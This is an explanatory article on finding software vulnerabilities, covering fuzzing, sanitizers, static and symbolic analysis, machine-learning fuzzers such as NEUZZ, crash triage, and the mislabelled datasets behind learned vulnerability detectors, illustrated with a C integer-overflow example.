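# Finding software vulnerabilities with machine learning and language models

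## What a vulnerability is and how tools looked for one before machine learning

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a security rule the program should enforce, for example by reading another user's mail or running commands on a company's server. For decades people found such flaws by reading code and by running programs on unusual inputs, using tools to speed up both. In the late 2010s researchers began to add machine learning to those tools. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do much of this work, and in 2026 they report thousands of flaws in widely used software. The older methods remain in use, often with a language model running them, and each still has its own limitations.

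A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave, and most bugs are harmless to security. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a fault should count as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or taking down a service. The CVE Program keeps the public register of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, called its CVE. For example, CVE-2022-40303 is a flaw in libxml2, a library that many programs use to read XML files. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of CVEs for 2025 at 48,244. People find more vulnerabilities than that count includes. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), which covers 23,907 bugs from one automated testing service, reports that people rarely file CVEs for the vulnerabilities among them. A zero-day is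 a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it.

A CWE number identifies a class of flaw. The libxml2 flaw is an integer overflow, which is CWE-190. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list, released version 5.0 in October 2026 with 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Most of the flaws discussed below belong to a few families.

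Memory corruption is the type of vulnerability that security researchers have studied longest. In C and C++, the programmer manages memory by hand, and a program can write past the end of a buffer (an overflow) or keep using memory after freeing it (a use-after-free). An attacker who controls the data involved can sometimes take over the program. Injection happens when a program runs text from a user as a command, as when a name typed into a web form contains instructions for the database behind it. A program with missing authorization carries out a request without checking that the requester is allowed to make it. A race condition depends on timing, as when one part of a program frees some memory after another part has checked it but before that part uses it. In a logic error, the code correctly follows a rule that is itself wrong, such as one that lets a shop refund the same order twice.

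Cross-site scripting (injection into a web page) ranked first in the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. Injection into databases ranked second, missing authorization fourth, and out-of-bounds writes, a form of memory corruption, fifth.

### One flaw in C

This function reads a list of records that another computer sends over the network. Each record takes 16 bytes.

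```c
int read_records(struct conn *c)
{
    if (c->state != READY)            /* handshake must come first */
        return -1;

    uint32_t count = read_u32(c);     /* the sender picks this number */
    uint32_t size  = count * 16;      /* can wrap around */
    uint8_t *table = malloc(size);
    if (table == NULL)
        return -1;

    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
        if (read_bytes(c, table + i * 16, 16) != 0)
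            break;                    /* no more data */

    c->table = table;
    return 0;
}
```

The variable `size` has 32 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps around to zero. Suppose the sender announces 268,435,457 records of 16 bytes each. The total is 4,294,967,312 bytes, which wraps around to 16. The program sets aside 16 bytes, room for one record, and then copies in as many records as the sender supplies. If the sender supplies just two, the second is written outside the buffer.

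MITRE's *CWE-190* reprints code containing the same mistake from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. In that code, 1,073,741,824 times 4 wraps to zero, and the program then writes data into a zero-byte buffer. The overflow and the bad write are two weaknesses in a chain, but they count as one vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules because the write goes wrong only when the multiplication overflows.

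### Fuzzing, and the sanitizer that makes it work

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the compiler adds counters that record which branches each input reaches. The fuzzer keeps every input that reaches a new branch, changes a few of its bits or bytes at random, and runs the program on the result. The fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes the generated bytes to the code under test.

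Suppose the harness sets the connection to `READY` and starts from a valid message with three records. One random change flips the top bit of `count`, turning 3 into 2,147,483,651. The multiplication wraps to 48, which is still enough room for three records. If another change has made the message longer, a fourth record goes out of bounds. Fuzzers try hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, so one can reasonably be expected to hit both changes together.

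Even then, the program may well not crash, because the extra 16 bytes can fall on memory that nothing reads until much later. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) presented a remedy that fuzzers still rely on. The tool is a sanitizer, which means it adds code that stops a program when it misuses memory and reports where. It surrounds each buffer with redzones, strips of memory the program may not touch, and keeps a map in which each byte records how many of the corresponding eight bytes of real memory the program may touch. Before each read or write, the added code divides the address by eight, adds a constant to find the map entry, and stops the program if the entry forbids the access. The tool also quarantines freed memory for a while, which exposes uses after free. AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average.

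In the example, the stray record begins exactly where the redzone does, so AddressSanitizer catches it. It would miss a write that jumped over the redzone into another valid buffer. Its report would also point to the copying of the record, leaving a person to trace the error back to the faulty multiplication. MITRE's *CWE-680* notes that such tools generally report the error condition and not the original mistake.

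The harness skipped the handshake. If it didn't, and the handshake required the sender to return a fresh random number in scrambled form, random changes to a message would almost never get past it, and the fuzzer could run for years without executing the multiplication. Fuzzers routinely fail this way on states that only a particular sequence of correct steps can reach. Coverage counters also don't guide the fuzzer toward a larger `count`, because a multiplication that wraps takes the same branch as one that does not. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a demonstration in which a fuzzer executed a function 1,910 times and never hit the single value that makes it divide by zero. The libxml2 flaw needs an input of more than two gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL stops at one megabyte.

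Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free public fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. Maintainers supply the harnesses, and Google runs several fuzzing engines with sanitizers around the clock on its own machines and reports any crashes. Google (2017) wrote that the service often caught new mistakes within hours of their being added to the code. By May 2025, according to the *OSS-Fuzz* project page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. But enrolment does not guarantee thorough testing. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer's two active fuzzers reached about 19% of its code.

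### Static analysis, symbolic execution and a human reader

Static analysis examines code without running it, so the handshake doesn't block it. The simplest tools look for patterns. A rule that flags any multiplication inside a call to `malloc`, the function that reserves memory, would miss this flaw because the multiplication is one line earlier. A looser rule that flags every multiplication near a `malloc` would find it but also flag a lot of safe code.

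Taint analysis is more selective. It marks data from an untrusted source, follows it through the program, and reports a flaw if the data reaches a dangerous operation, called the sink. Here `read_u32` is the source and `malloc` is the sink, the path between them takes two lines, and the report is correct. If a check in another file closed the connection whenever a message announced more than 1,000 records, the function would be safe, but an analyzer that loses track of values between files would still report it. A report of a flaw that doesn't exist is called a false positive.

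Better engineering reduces false reports but cannot eliminate them without making a tool worse in some other way. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is free of vulnerabilities, as *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues) points out, so a static tool has to approximate. Integer overflow is especially awkward because programmers sometimes use it on purpose, for example in random-number generators and message encoding, as *IntPatch* (2010) notes. Static analysis can still work well. *Improving Integer Security for Systems with KINT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2012) described a tool that turned C code into constraints and used a solver to decide whether an integer error could occur. The tool found more than 100 errors in the Linux kernel, OpenSSH and a web server that were then confirmed and fixed, and much of its design was meant to reduce false reports.

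Symbolic execution uses a solver too, but follows one path through the program at a time. It treats the input as an unknown, here *n* for `count`, and collects the conditions under which the program takes that path. Then it adds the condition for an error: the size after wrapping is smaller than the true size,

(16 × *n*) mod 2³² < 16 × *n*.

Any *n* from 268,435,456 upward satisfies this, and the solver returns one, which gives a concrete input to try. Where a fuzzer would have to guess a 32-bit password, with one chance in about 4.3 billion, the solver simply reads it off the comparison. (The concolic variety starts from an ordinary run on a concrete input and solves for ways to leave its path.)

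The number of paths limits symbolic execution. The loop in `read_records` can stop after any record, so it has one path for each possible length. If the program also treated each record in one of two ways, thirty records would give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, from a few lines of code. Bajaj and colleagues write that symbolic execution is precise but does not scale, while fuzzing scales but may miss paths.

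An experienced reader needs perhaps a minute to review this function. The multiplication looks suspicious, the number comes from the sender, and nothing limits it. The reader can also look for the check in the other file and search the rest of the program for similar mistakes (variant analysis). MITRE rates manual analysis as highly effective for integer overflows and possibly better than strictly automated techniques, especially for weaknesses in design and business rules. But a reviewer has to read the right file, which is difficult in a large program. The Linux kernel has over 30 million lines of C, and one person reading a thousand lines a day would need about 120 working years to read them all. According to DARPA (2016), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, the Heartbleed flaw exposed data on an estimated half million secure web servers and sat in open-source code for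 nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it in 2014.

### Oracles, precision and recall

Unlike the other tools here, AddressSanitizer produces reports that a person hardly needs to check. It is a very good oracle for memory errors, an oracle being any check that decides automatically whether a suspected flaw is real. No correct program writes outside its buffers, so the check requires no knowledge of what the program is for. Serebryany and colleagues reported no false positives, apart from some early cases that they had fixed. However, the tool detects only memory misuse, and someone still has to decide which crashes are distinct, which are serious, and whether an attacker could send the input that triggers them.

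Logic errors have no such universal rule. For example, a customer on a shop's website might change the order number in the address bar and get a stranger's invoice. Nothing crashes, the page is well formed, and the server's log looks normal. The result is wrong only because invoices are private, and the developers may never have written that rule down. A fuzzer can find logic errors if someone first writes the rule as a check. OSS-Fuzz found an arithmetic mistake in OpenSSL, the encryption library, and a check for arithmetic is easy to imagine, such as computing the answer a second way and comparing the results. Checking who may see an invoice requires a person, or something else that can work out what the program is supposed to do.

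Precision and recall describe how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its reports that are true, and recall is the share of existing flaws that it reports. If a program has 40 flaws and a tool makes 50 reports, 10 of them true, the tool's precision is 20% and its recall is 25%. Low precision wastes maintainers' time. Recall is much harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program.

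### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, the last large test of what automation could do without language models. More than 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Their machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack the rivals' copies and patch their own, with no human help. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize. Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that Mayhem used symbolic execution and won even though it crashed more than halfway through.

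The organizers had simplified the task by running the programs on a purpose-built operating system with only seven system calls. The machines still exploited only 20 of 82 programs, according to the introduction of *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), though a later passage puts the total number of programs at 87. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. DARPA's programme manager had said beforehand that any place but last would be shocking. Mayhem did come last, though at times it was ahead of some of the human teams.

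Shoshitaishvili and colleagues thought the machines were held back because they could not follow the logic of some programs, such as text-based games, and so could not produce the inputs that lead into their deeper states. They let the third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, request inputs from people without security expertise, and the number of bugs it found in 85 programs rose from 36 to 56. These people contributed only an ordinary understanding of what a user was supposed to do in each program. The result now brings to mind language models, which DARPA put at the centre of its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025.

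A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and source code to predict how a text continues. On its own, it only generates text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a code browser or a debugger and acting on the results. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. An agent examining `read_records` could trace `count` back to the network, write a script that completes the handshake and announces too many records, and run the program under AddressSanitizer. If the program stops at the redzone, the script is a proof of concept, meaning an input or script that shows a flaw exists by triggering it.

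## 2017 to 2022: learning which inputs to try and how to sort crashes

A coverage-guided fuzzer repeats the same loop millions of times a day. In each pass, as *SLOPT* (Koike, Katsura and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the fuzzer picks an old input to change (a seed), decides how many new inputs to make from it, and chooses what kind of change to make and where. A change, or mutation, might flip a bit or insert a fixed string of bytes. Fuzzers such as AFL make these choices with rules of thumb and random numbers. From 2017, researchers tried to make them with machine learning. Training data took almost no effort to collect, because every run of the program shows whether an input reached new code.

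### A network that writes PDF files

Random changes work poorly on files with a strict format because the program immediately rejects most of the results. A fuzzer can build valid files from a written grammar of the format, but someone has to write the grammar, and the PDF specification is over 1,300 pages long. In *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) learned the format from examples instead. They extracted about 63,000 objects from 534 PDF files. Objects are the blocks of text that make up much of a PDF. They then trained a recurrent neural network on these objects to predict the next character. This kind of network reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

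To produce a new object, their program starts with the letters `obj`, picks the next character at random, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, and repeats until it has written `endobj`. Always picking the most likely character would give the same object every time. With random picks, the PDF parser in Microsoft's Edge browser read more than 70% of the files without an error.

Well-formed files rarely exercise the code that handles errors, so the SampleFuzz algorithm adds mistakes where the network's predictions are most confident. If the character drawn has a probability above 0.9, the algorithm replaces it one time in ten with the least likely character. For example, the letter after `/Typ` is almost certainly `e`, so that is a good place for a wrong letter.

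In a test with 30,000 files per method, SampleFuzz made the parser execute 567,634 distinct instructions. Random changes to real objects, with no learning, reached 564,195, or 0.6% fewer. The PDF files into which the objects were inserted already accounted for most of these instructions. None of the methods found a bug in these runs, but Microsoft had already fuzzed the parser for months. A later run of nearly five days made random changes to the network's objects instead of using SampleFuzz, and found one stack overflow.

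The network also learned nothing about the program being tested. In *Optimizing seed inputs in fuzzing with machine learning* (2019), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the relation between PDF files and the execution paths they trigger in a viewer, and reported significantly higher coverage. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Fuzz Testing Web Browsers* (2018) applied the approach to HTML.

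### NEUZZ: using a gradient to pick the bytes

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to decide which bytes of an existing input to change. If a program's check accepts only one value of a byte, the other 255 all fail in the same way, and the result doesn't indicate which of them are close. The output of a neural network trained to imitate the program changes gradually as the input changes, so a search can follow its slope.

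NEUZZ first runs AFL for an hour, which yields about 2,000 inputs for each program and a record of the branches each input reached. It then trains a network that takes the bytes of an input *x* and gives a number *fᵢ(x)* between 0 and 1 for each branch *i*, predicting whether the input reaches it. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the input really reached the branch and 0 when it did not, training reduces the error

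−(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*yᵢ* log *fᵢ(x)* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *fᵢ(x)*)]

over all the recorded inputs, where *n* is the number of branches. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to this sum and a confident right one adds almost nothing. Training took under two minutes on a graphics card, and the networks reached about 95% accuracy on inputs held back from training.

Next, NEUZZ picks a branch *i* and computes the gradient ∂*fᵢ*/∂*xⱼ*, which measures how strongly the prediction for that branch responds to each byte *j*. It takes the few bytes with the largest gradients and adds or subtracts every amount from 1 to 255, keeping each result between 0 and 255. It repeats this with larger groups of bytes, making 5,120 new inputs from one seed. After a million new inputs, it adds those that reached new branches to its training data and retrains the network.

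The function `read_records` shows why this might work. The bytes of `count` affect whether its loop ends normally or at `break`, so their gradient should be large. Suppose `count` is three in a message that contains four records, and NEUZZ tries all 256 values of the top byte of `count` while leaving the rest of the message unchanged. Fifteen of those values put the fourth record outside the buffer, as in the earlier fuzzing example. NEUZZ did find many bugs of this sort, where an extreme input value led to a faulty calculation or memory request.

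However, NEUZZ's network has outputs only for branches that some training input has already reached, so its gradient can't point directly to a branch that no input has taken. NEUZZ has to find new branches by changing the bytes that control known ones.

In 24-hour runs on ten real programs, She and colleagues counted 60 bugs found by NEUZZ and 29 by AFL. On `readelf`, a tool that displays the structure of Linux program files, NEUZZ added 4,942 branches and AFL added 746. Those figures exclude the 4,490 branches from an initial hour of AFL, which both fuzzers started with. Including them gives roughly 9,400 for NEUZZ and 5,200 for AFL, a much smaller ratio. On the compression library zlib, the two fuzzers performed about equally.

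NEUZZ also found bugs planted in test programs behind four-byte passwords, which a fuzzer has almost no chance of guessing whole. It used a modified compiler to make each byte's comparison visible, located the first byte with the gradient, and then needed at most 1,024 attempts, 256 for each of the four bytes. It found 1,582 of the 2,136 listed bugs in the program `who`. Angora, a fuzzer that locates the bytes by taint tracking and uses no neural network, found 1,541.

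### The re-evaluation and the reply

NEUZZ's successors included MTFuzz and PreFuzz. In *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reported that PreFuzz achieved significantly higher coverage than both NEUZZ and MTFuzz. It remained unclear whether any of these fuzzers was better than a good ordinary fuzzer.

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested this on 23 programs. They ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on each program and repeated every run 30 times, because fuzzing is random and a single run can be lucky. This took nearly two years of machine time per fuzzer. AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. They attributed the gap to limits of the method, faults in the published software and weaknesses in the earlier experiments. They fixed the practical faults in a new version, Neuzz++,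 which performed better. Ordinary fuzzers still almost always beat the neural ones, which suggests that poor engineering was only part of the problem.

She, Pei and colleagues, who created NEUZZ, replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (2024) that the re-evaluation's main conclusion was wrong because its software contained serious bugs. They reported an initialization error, a crash, and mistakes in collecting the training data and the results, and they also objected to noisy training data. When they reran four programs, NEUZZ outperformed AFL. If they are right about the bugs, the score of 20 out of 23 is unreliable, but four programs are too few to support the original claim that NEUZZ has a large advantage on software in general.

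### Schedulers that learn during the run

*A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) found little research on using machine learning to select seeds, and warned that a model trained on some programs might not transfer to others. *MEUZZ* (2020) applied machine learning to hybrid fuzzing, in which a fuzzer works alongside a concolic engine. The order of the seeds matters because the engine is too slow to explore all of them.

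Bandit methods largely avoid the transfer problem because they can learn from scratch on each program. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler wants to play the best machine but has to try the others to find out which it is. In a fuzzer, the machines can be seeds or kinds of mutation, and a payout is an input that reaches new code.

*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheduler of this kind, T-Scheduler. For every branch it keeps two counts, α and β, both starting at 1. When an input that covers the branch reveals something new, α goes up by one. Otherwise β does. To choose the next seed, the scheduler draws a random number for each branch from the Beta(α, β) distribution, whose average is α/(α + β), and takes the best seed for the branch with the highest draw. A branch with 3 successes in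 30 tries has an average of 4/32, or 0.125. A branch just discovered has an average of 0.5 and will usually win until repeated failures bring its average down. A correction also favours branches that few inputs reach.

T-Scheduler's gain was small. Over ten trials, its best version triggered known bugs 477 times, against 472 for the default schedule of AFL++, the successor to AFL. On coverage, one of AFL++'s hand-written schedules was best or tied for best on 16 of 19 programs, while the top learned schedule was best or tied on 13. Learning also takes time that the fuzzer could spend running inputs. Luo and colleagues found that AFL-HIER, an earlier fuzzer with a learned scheduler, had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s scheduler, with no benefit.

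Choosing mutations this way worked somewhat better. Fuzzers normally apply several kinds of mutation to one input, which makes it unclear which kind led to new code. Koike and colleagues applied one kind at a time so the bandit could learn from the result. Their fuzzer covered more code than AFL++ on all ten programs in their main test. It also found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs that OSS-Fuzz was already testing.

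The leading systems no longer use these methods. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the fuzzing techniques of the seven finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and none resembles NEUZZ. The teams ran inputs with ordinary fuzzers, and six of them had language models write Python scripts to generate the seeds. A language model's training data usually includes a format like PDF, so nobody needs to collect 63,000 objects and train a network for that format alone.

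### Counting bugs from crashes

A fuzzer can trigger the same bug thousands of times, so someone has to group the crashes by bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the usual method as one of the oldest. A tool computes a short code, called a hash, from the stack trace, which is the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed. Crashes with the same hash count as one bug. AFL instead uses coverage, treating a crash as new if it takes a branch that no earlier crash took or misses one that all earlier crashes took.

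Both methods go wrong easily. If the login code and the file-transfer code both call `read_records`, one faulty multiplication in that function produces two stack traces and looks like two bugs. Comparing only the innermost function would fix this, but would also merge two different mistakes in the same function. Some tools compute both a coarse and a fine hash because neither is always right.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured the errors on `cxxfilt`, a tool that makes compiler-generated names readable. The researchers ran crashing inputs on successive versions of the program, grouped them by the change that stopped the crash, and found nine bugs. Stack hashing gave 595 and the coverage method gave 57,044. Stack hashing can also undercount, when separate bugs produce the same hash. She and colleagues had used stack traces to tell memory bugs apart in the earlier comparison, so their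 totals of 60 for NEUZZ and 29 for AFL may both be too high.

*FuzzerAid* (2022) grouped crashes by "fault signatures", small programs cut down from the original that still reproduce the failure. If another crashing input also makes the small program fail, the two crashes go in the same group. The researchers checked the groups against the developers' patches. If a patch stops an input from crashing the program, the input belongs to the bug that the patch fixed. This test is better than comparing traces, but it is imperfect. In the `cxxfilt` study, four inputs stopped crashing after changes that the researchers could not connect with the crash.

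### From the crash back to the mistake

After crashes are grouped, someone still has to find their causes, such as the faulty multiplication behind AddressSanitizer's report on `read_records`. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* describes RETracer, a tool that works backwards from a snapshot of the crashed program's memory. It identifies the pointer that caused the crash, then the instruction that gave the pointer its bad value, and keeps tracing back from there. In `read_records`, tracing back from the stray write leads to the call to `malloc`, one line below the multiplication.

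In statistical root-cause analysis, a tool makes small changes to a crashing input, runs the variants, and looks for a simple condition that distinguishes those that crash from those that don't. In `read_records`, `size` would be smaller than `count` in every crashing run. Because `size` is computed as 16 times `count`, this can happen only if the result wraps around, so the condition points to the multiplication. Some runs would meet the condition without crashing, because their messages contain too few records to overrun the buffer. The tool therefore ranks suspicious conditions, and someone still has to read the code to decide which one is the cause.

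Language-model agents can do that reading. An agent can open the functions named in a stack trace, propose a cause, change the code and rerun the crashing inputs. But according to Zhang and colleagues, only two of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, used language models to decide which crashes were duplicates. The other five used conventional methods. Teams could gain up to seven points for correctly linking all the findings about one vulnerability and lose up to seven for linking them wrongly. The organizers also tested each patch against every team's crashing inputs, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

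## From 2018: models trained to label code as vulnerable, and the data that misled them

A fuzzer has to run a program to find flaws in it, but from 2018 researchers also trained neural networks to find them from source code alone. In the most common form of the task, the model receives the text of one function, such as `read_records`, and answers "vulnerable" or "safe". The network learns patterns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write rules for it as they do for a static analyzer. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, counted 81 papers on learned detectors in leading journals and conferences from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them defined the task as judging one function at a time. Many reported high scores, but many of the labels were wrong, and the scores were a poor measure of how well a model could find real flaws.

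### Slices, graphs and transformers

*VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first of these detectors. It works on pieces of code smaller than a function, which the paper calls code gadgets. The system finds each call to a library function, since many flaws involve one, and gathers the lines connected with the call's arguments. In `read_records`, it would start at `malloc(size)` and gather the line that computes `size` and the line that reads `count`, leaving out the handshake check. It then replaces the programmer's own names with neutral ones and passes the result to a recurrent network, which processes the code in both directions because a later line can matter as much as an earlier one.

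Most papers in this field report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

On one set of buffer errors, VulDeePecker reached an F1 score of 90.5%, against 47.3% for Checkmarx, a commercial static analyzer. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. However, over 90% of the programs that Li and colleagues had collected came from a US government archive of test cases, many of them artificial. The detector wrongly flagged 22.9% of the safe code gadgets from real software, compared with 3.4% of those from the archive. It also detected four flaws in Xen, Seamonkey and Libav that the vendors had fixed without announcing them. All four already had CVEs in QEMU, Firefox or FFmpeg, which were among the projects that supplied the training data, so the network may only have recognized copied code.

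Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, moved to whole functions and turned each one into a graph. The nodes are pieces of syntax, such as the multiplication `count * 16` and the name `count` inside it. Four kinds of edge connect them, for the nesting of the syntax, the order of execution, the flow of data between variables, and the order of the words in the text. Each node starts as a list of numbers describing its code and its type. The network then updates every node *v* in repeated rounds:

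*h*ᵥ⁽ᵗ⁾ = GRU(*h*ᵥ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, Σₚ *a*ᵥ,ₚ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

Here *h*ᵥ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the node's list of numbers after round *t*, *a*ᵥ,ₚ is the information from its neighbours along edges of kind *p*, and GRU is a small trained network that mixes the new information with the old. After a few rounds, the numbers for the `malloc` call also reflect the multiplication whose result it receives. The last layers combine all the nodes into a single probability. Devign scored 8.68% higher on F1, on average, than earlier methods and reached 74% accuracy in a test on 40 recent CVEs.

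Researchers then turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *LineVul*, Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a model already trained on a large amount of code, by continuing its training on labelled functions. They reported F1 scores 160% to 379% higher than those of earlier methods. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, trained LineVul on the BigVul dataset, where it reached 92% precision and 77% recall. A later detector, DeepDFA, reached an F1 score of 96% on the same dataset.

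Ristea and colleagues plotted the F1 scores that papers had reported over the years on the three most popular datasets. They found no significant upward trend on any of them, even though paper after paper claimed an improvement.

### How a fix became a label

A network needs thousands of labelled examples, and an expert may take many minutes to judge one function. Dataset builders therefore used the public commits, or recorded code changes, of open-source projects. BigVul, from 2020, starts from commits that fix CVEs in 348 projects. It labels the old version of every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, and the unchanged functions in the same files as safe. DiverseVul, from 2023, uses much the same method and has about 349,000 functions.

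Zhou and colleagues put more work into their dataset, Devign. They searched commit messages for words such as "injection", and a team then spent about 600 hours deciding which of the commits fixed a vulnerability. But the team labeled whole commits, and each function got its label from the commit that changed it. The published part of the dataset has about 27,000 functions from two projects, QEMU and FFmpeg.

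Suppose a developer fixes `read_records` by adding a parameter that limits the number of records. Every function that calls it then needs a small change, and the dataset labels all of them vulnerable. If the developer also tidies the spacing in a nearby function, the dataset labels that function vulnerable too.

Three groups checked samples by hand: Croft and colleagues, Risse and colleagues, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each reported as correct. Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from the paper that introduced DiverseVul. The D2A dataset relies on warnings from a static analyzer.

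| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 46% | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 5.8% | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | – | 65% | 60% |
| D2A | 1.4% | 29% | – | – |

Estimates of the share of correct labels in Devign range from 24% to 80%, a wider spread than sampling error alone can explain, even with samples of only 50 to 100 functions. The reviewers also used different standards. According to Risse and colleagues, a label could count as correct in the 2023 study if the function merely called a vulnerable one, while they required the function itself to be at fault. The error rate therefore depends on what counts as a correct label, but even the most lenient reviewers found one label in five wrong in Devign and nearly half wrong in BigVul.

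Risse and colleagues attributed 38% of the wrong labels they found in Devign, 48% in BigVul and 66% in DiverseVul to knock-on changes like those to the callers of `read_records`. The largest source of error in Devign was commits that did not fix a vulnerability. Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, supplied 36% of BigVul's vulnerable entries, and Croft and colleagues found that most of Chromium's vulnerability reports were linked to the wrong commits in BigVul.

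LineVul learned these errors. Croft and colleagues tested it on the functions they had checked, all of them labelled "vulnerable". On BigVul, where 46% of the labels in the sample were wrong, its precision was 50% lower under the corrected labels than under the original ones, so the model flagged wrongly labelled functions about as readily as vulnerable ones. It had learned to recognize code that security fixes tend to change, whether or not that code was flawed.

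The "safe" labels are doubtful too, because a function that no fix has touched may contain a flaw nobody has found. Some functions appear in BigVul first as safe and then, after someone discovered the flaw, as vulnerable.

Duplicates caused a different problem, because a function that appears in both the training set and the test set tests only the model's memory. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring differences in spacing, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul had exact copies in the training data, as did 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, a similar dataset. Croft and colleagues also counted near-copies, which made up 98% of D2A. When they removed the copies that the training and test sets shared, LineVul's recall on D2A dropped from 63% to 5%. Its recall on BigVul hardly changed, so duplicates can't explain the high scores there.

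Random splitting also let models train on code newer than some of the code they were tested on, whereas in practice a detector has to find flaws in code written after its training. A single commit may fix the same mistake in several functions, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

### Ten vulnerable functions in a thousand

Nearly half the functions in the Devign dataset are labeled vulnerable. The share is far smaller in real programs, so a detector that does well on Devign may be less useful in practice. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), an early critique, found that existing datasets were too simple and that models were poorly prepared for this imbalance.

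Take a program with 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a detector that catches 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the 990 safe functions, or about 50. Of its 59 or so reports, 9 are true, so its precision is about 15%. In general, if *π* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false alarms,

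precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

On a dataset where half the functions are vulnerable, the same detector would have 95% precision and an F1 score of 92%. On the program with 10 vulnerable functions in 1,000, its F1 score is 26%. For half of its reports there to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% with no loss of recall. The share of vulnerable functions in real projects may be even lower than 1%. Ristea and colleagues list a dataset, Real-Vul, that rebuilds whole projects from BigVul's records, and only 0.3% of its functions are vulnerable. At that share, the detector's precision would be 5%.

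With VulDeePecker's false-alarm rate of 22.9% on real software, fewer than 4% of its reports would be true if one gadget in a hundred were vulnerable. Accuracy, another popular measure, is even less informative, because a model that always answered "safe" would be 99% accurate on the program above.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, to remove as many of these faults as they could. They merged BigVul, DiverseVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul, but left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. To remove duplicates, they stripped the spaces and line breaks from every function, hashed the remaining text and kept one function per hash.

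They then labeled a function "vulnerable" only if it met at least one of two rules. The first required that the fix changed no other function. The second required that the CVE's description in the US National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file when the fix changed only one function there. In samples of 50, reviewers judged 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. The oldest 80% are for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, with functions from the same commit kept in the same set.

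These rules discard many fixes that span several functions, so PrimeVul over-represents flaws confined to one function. This should, if anything, help detectors that are given only one function at a time.

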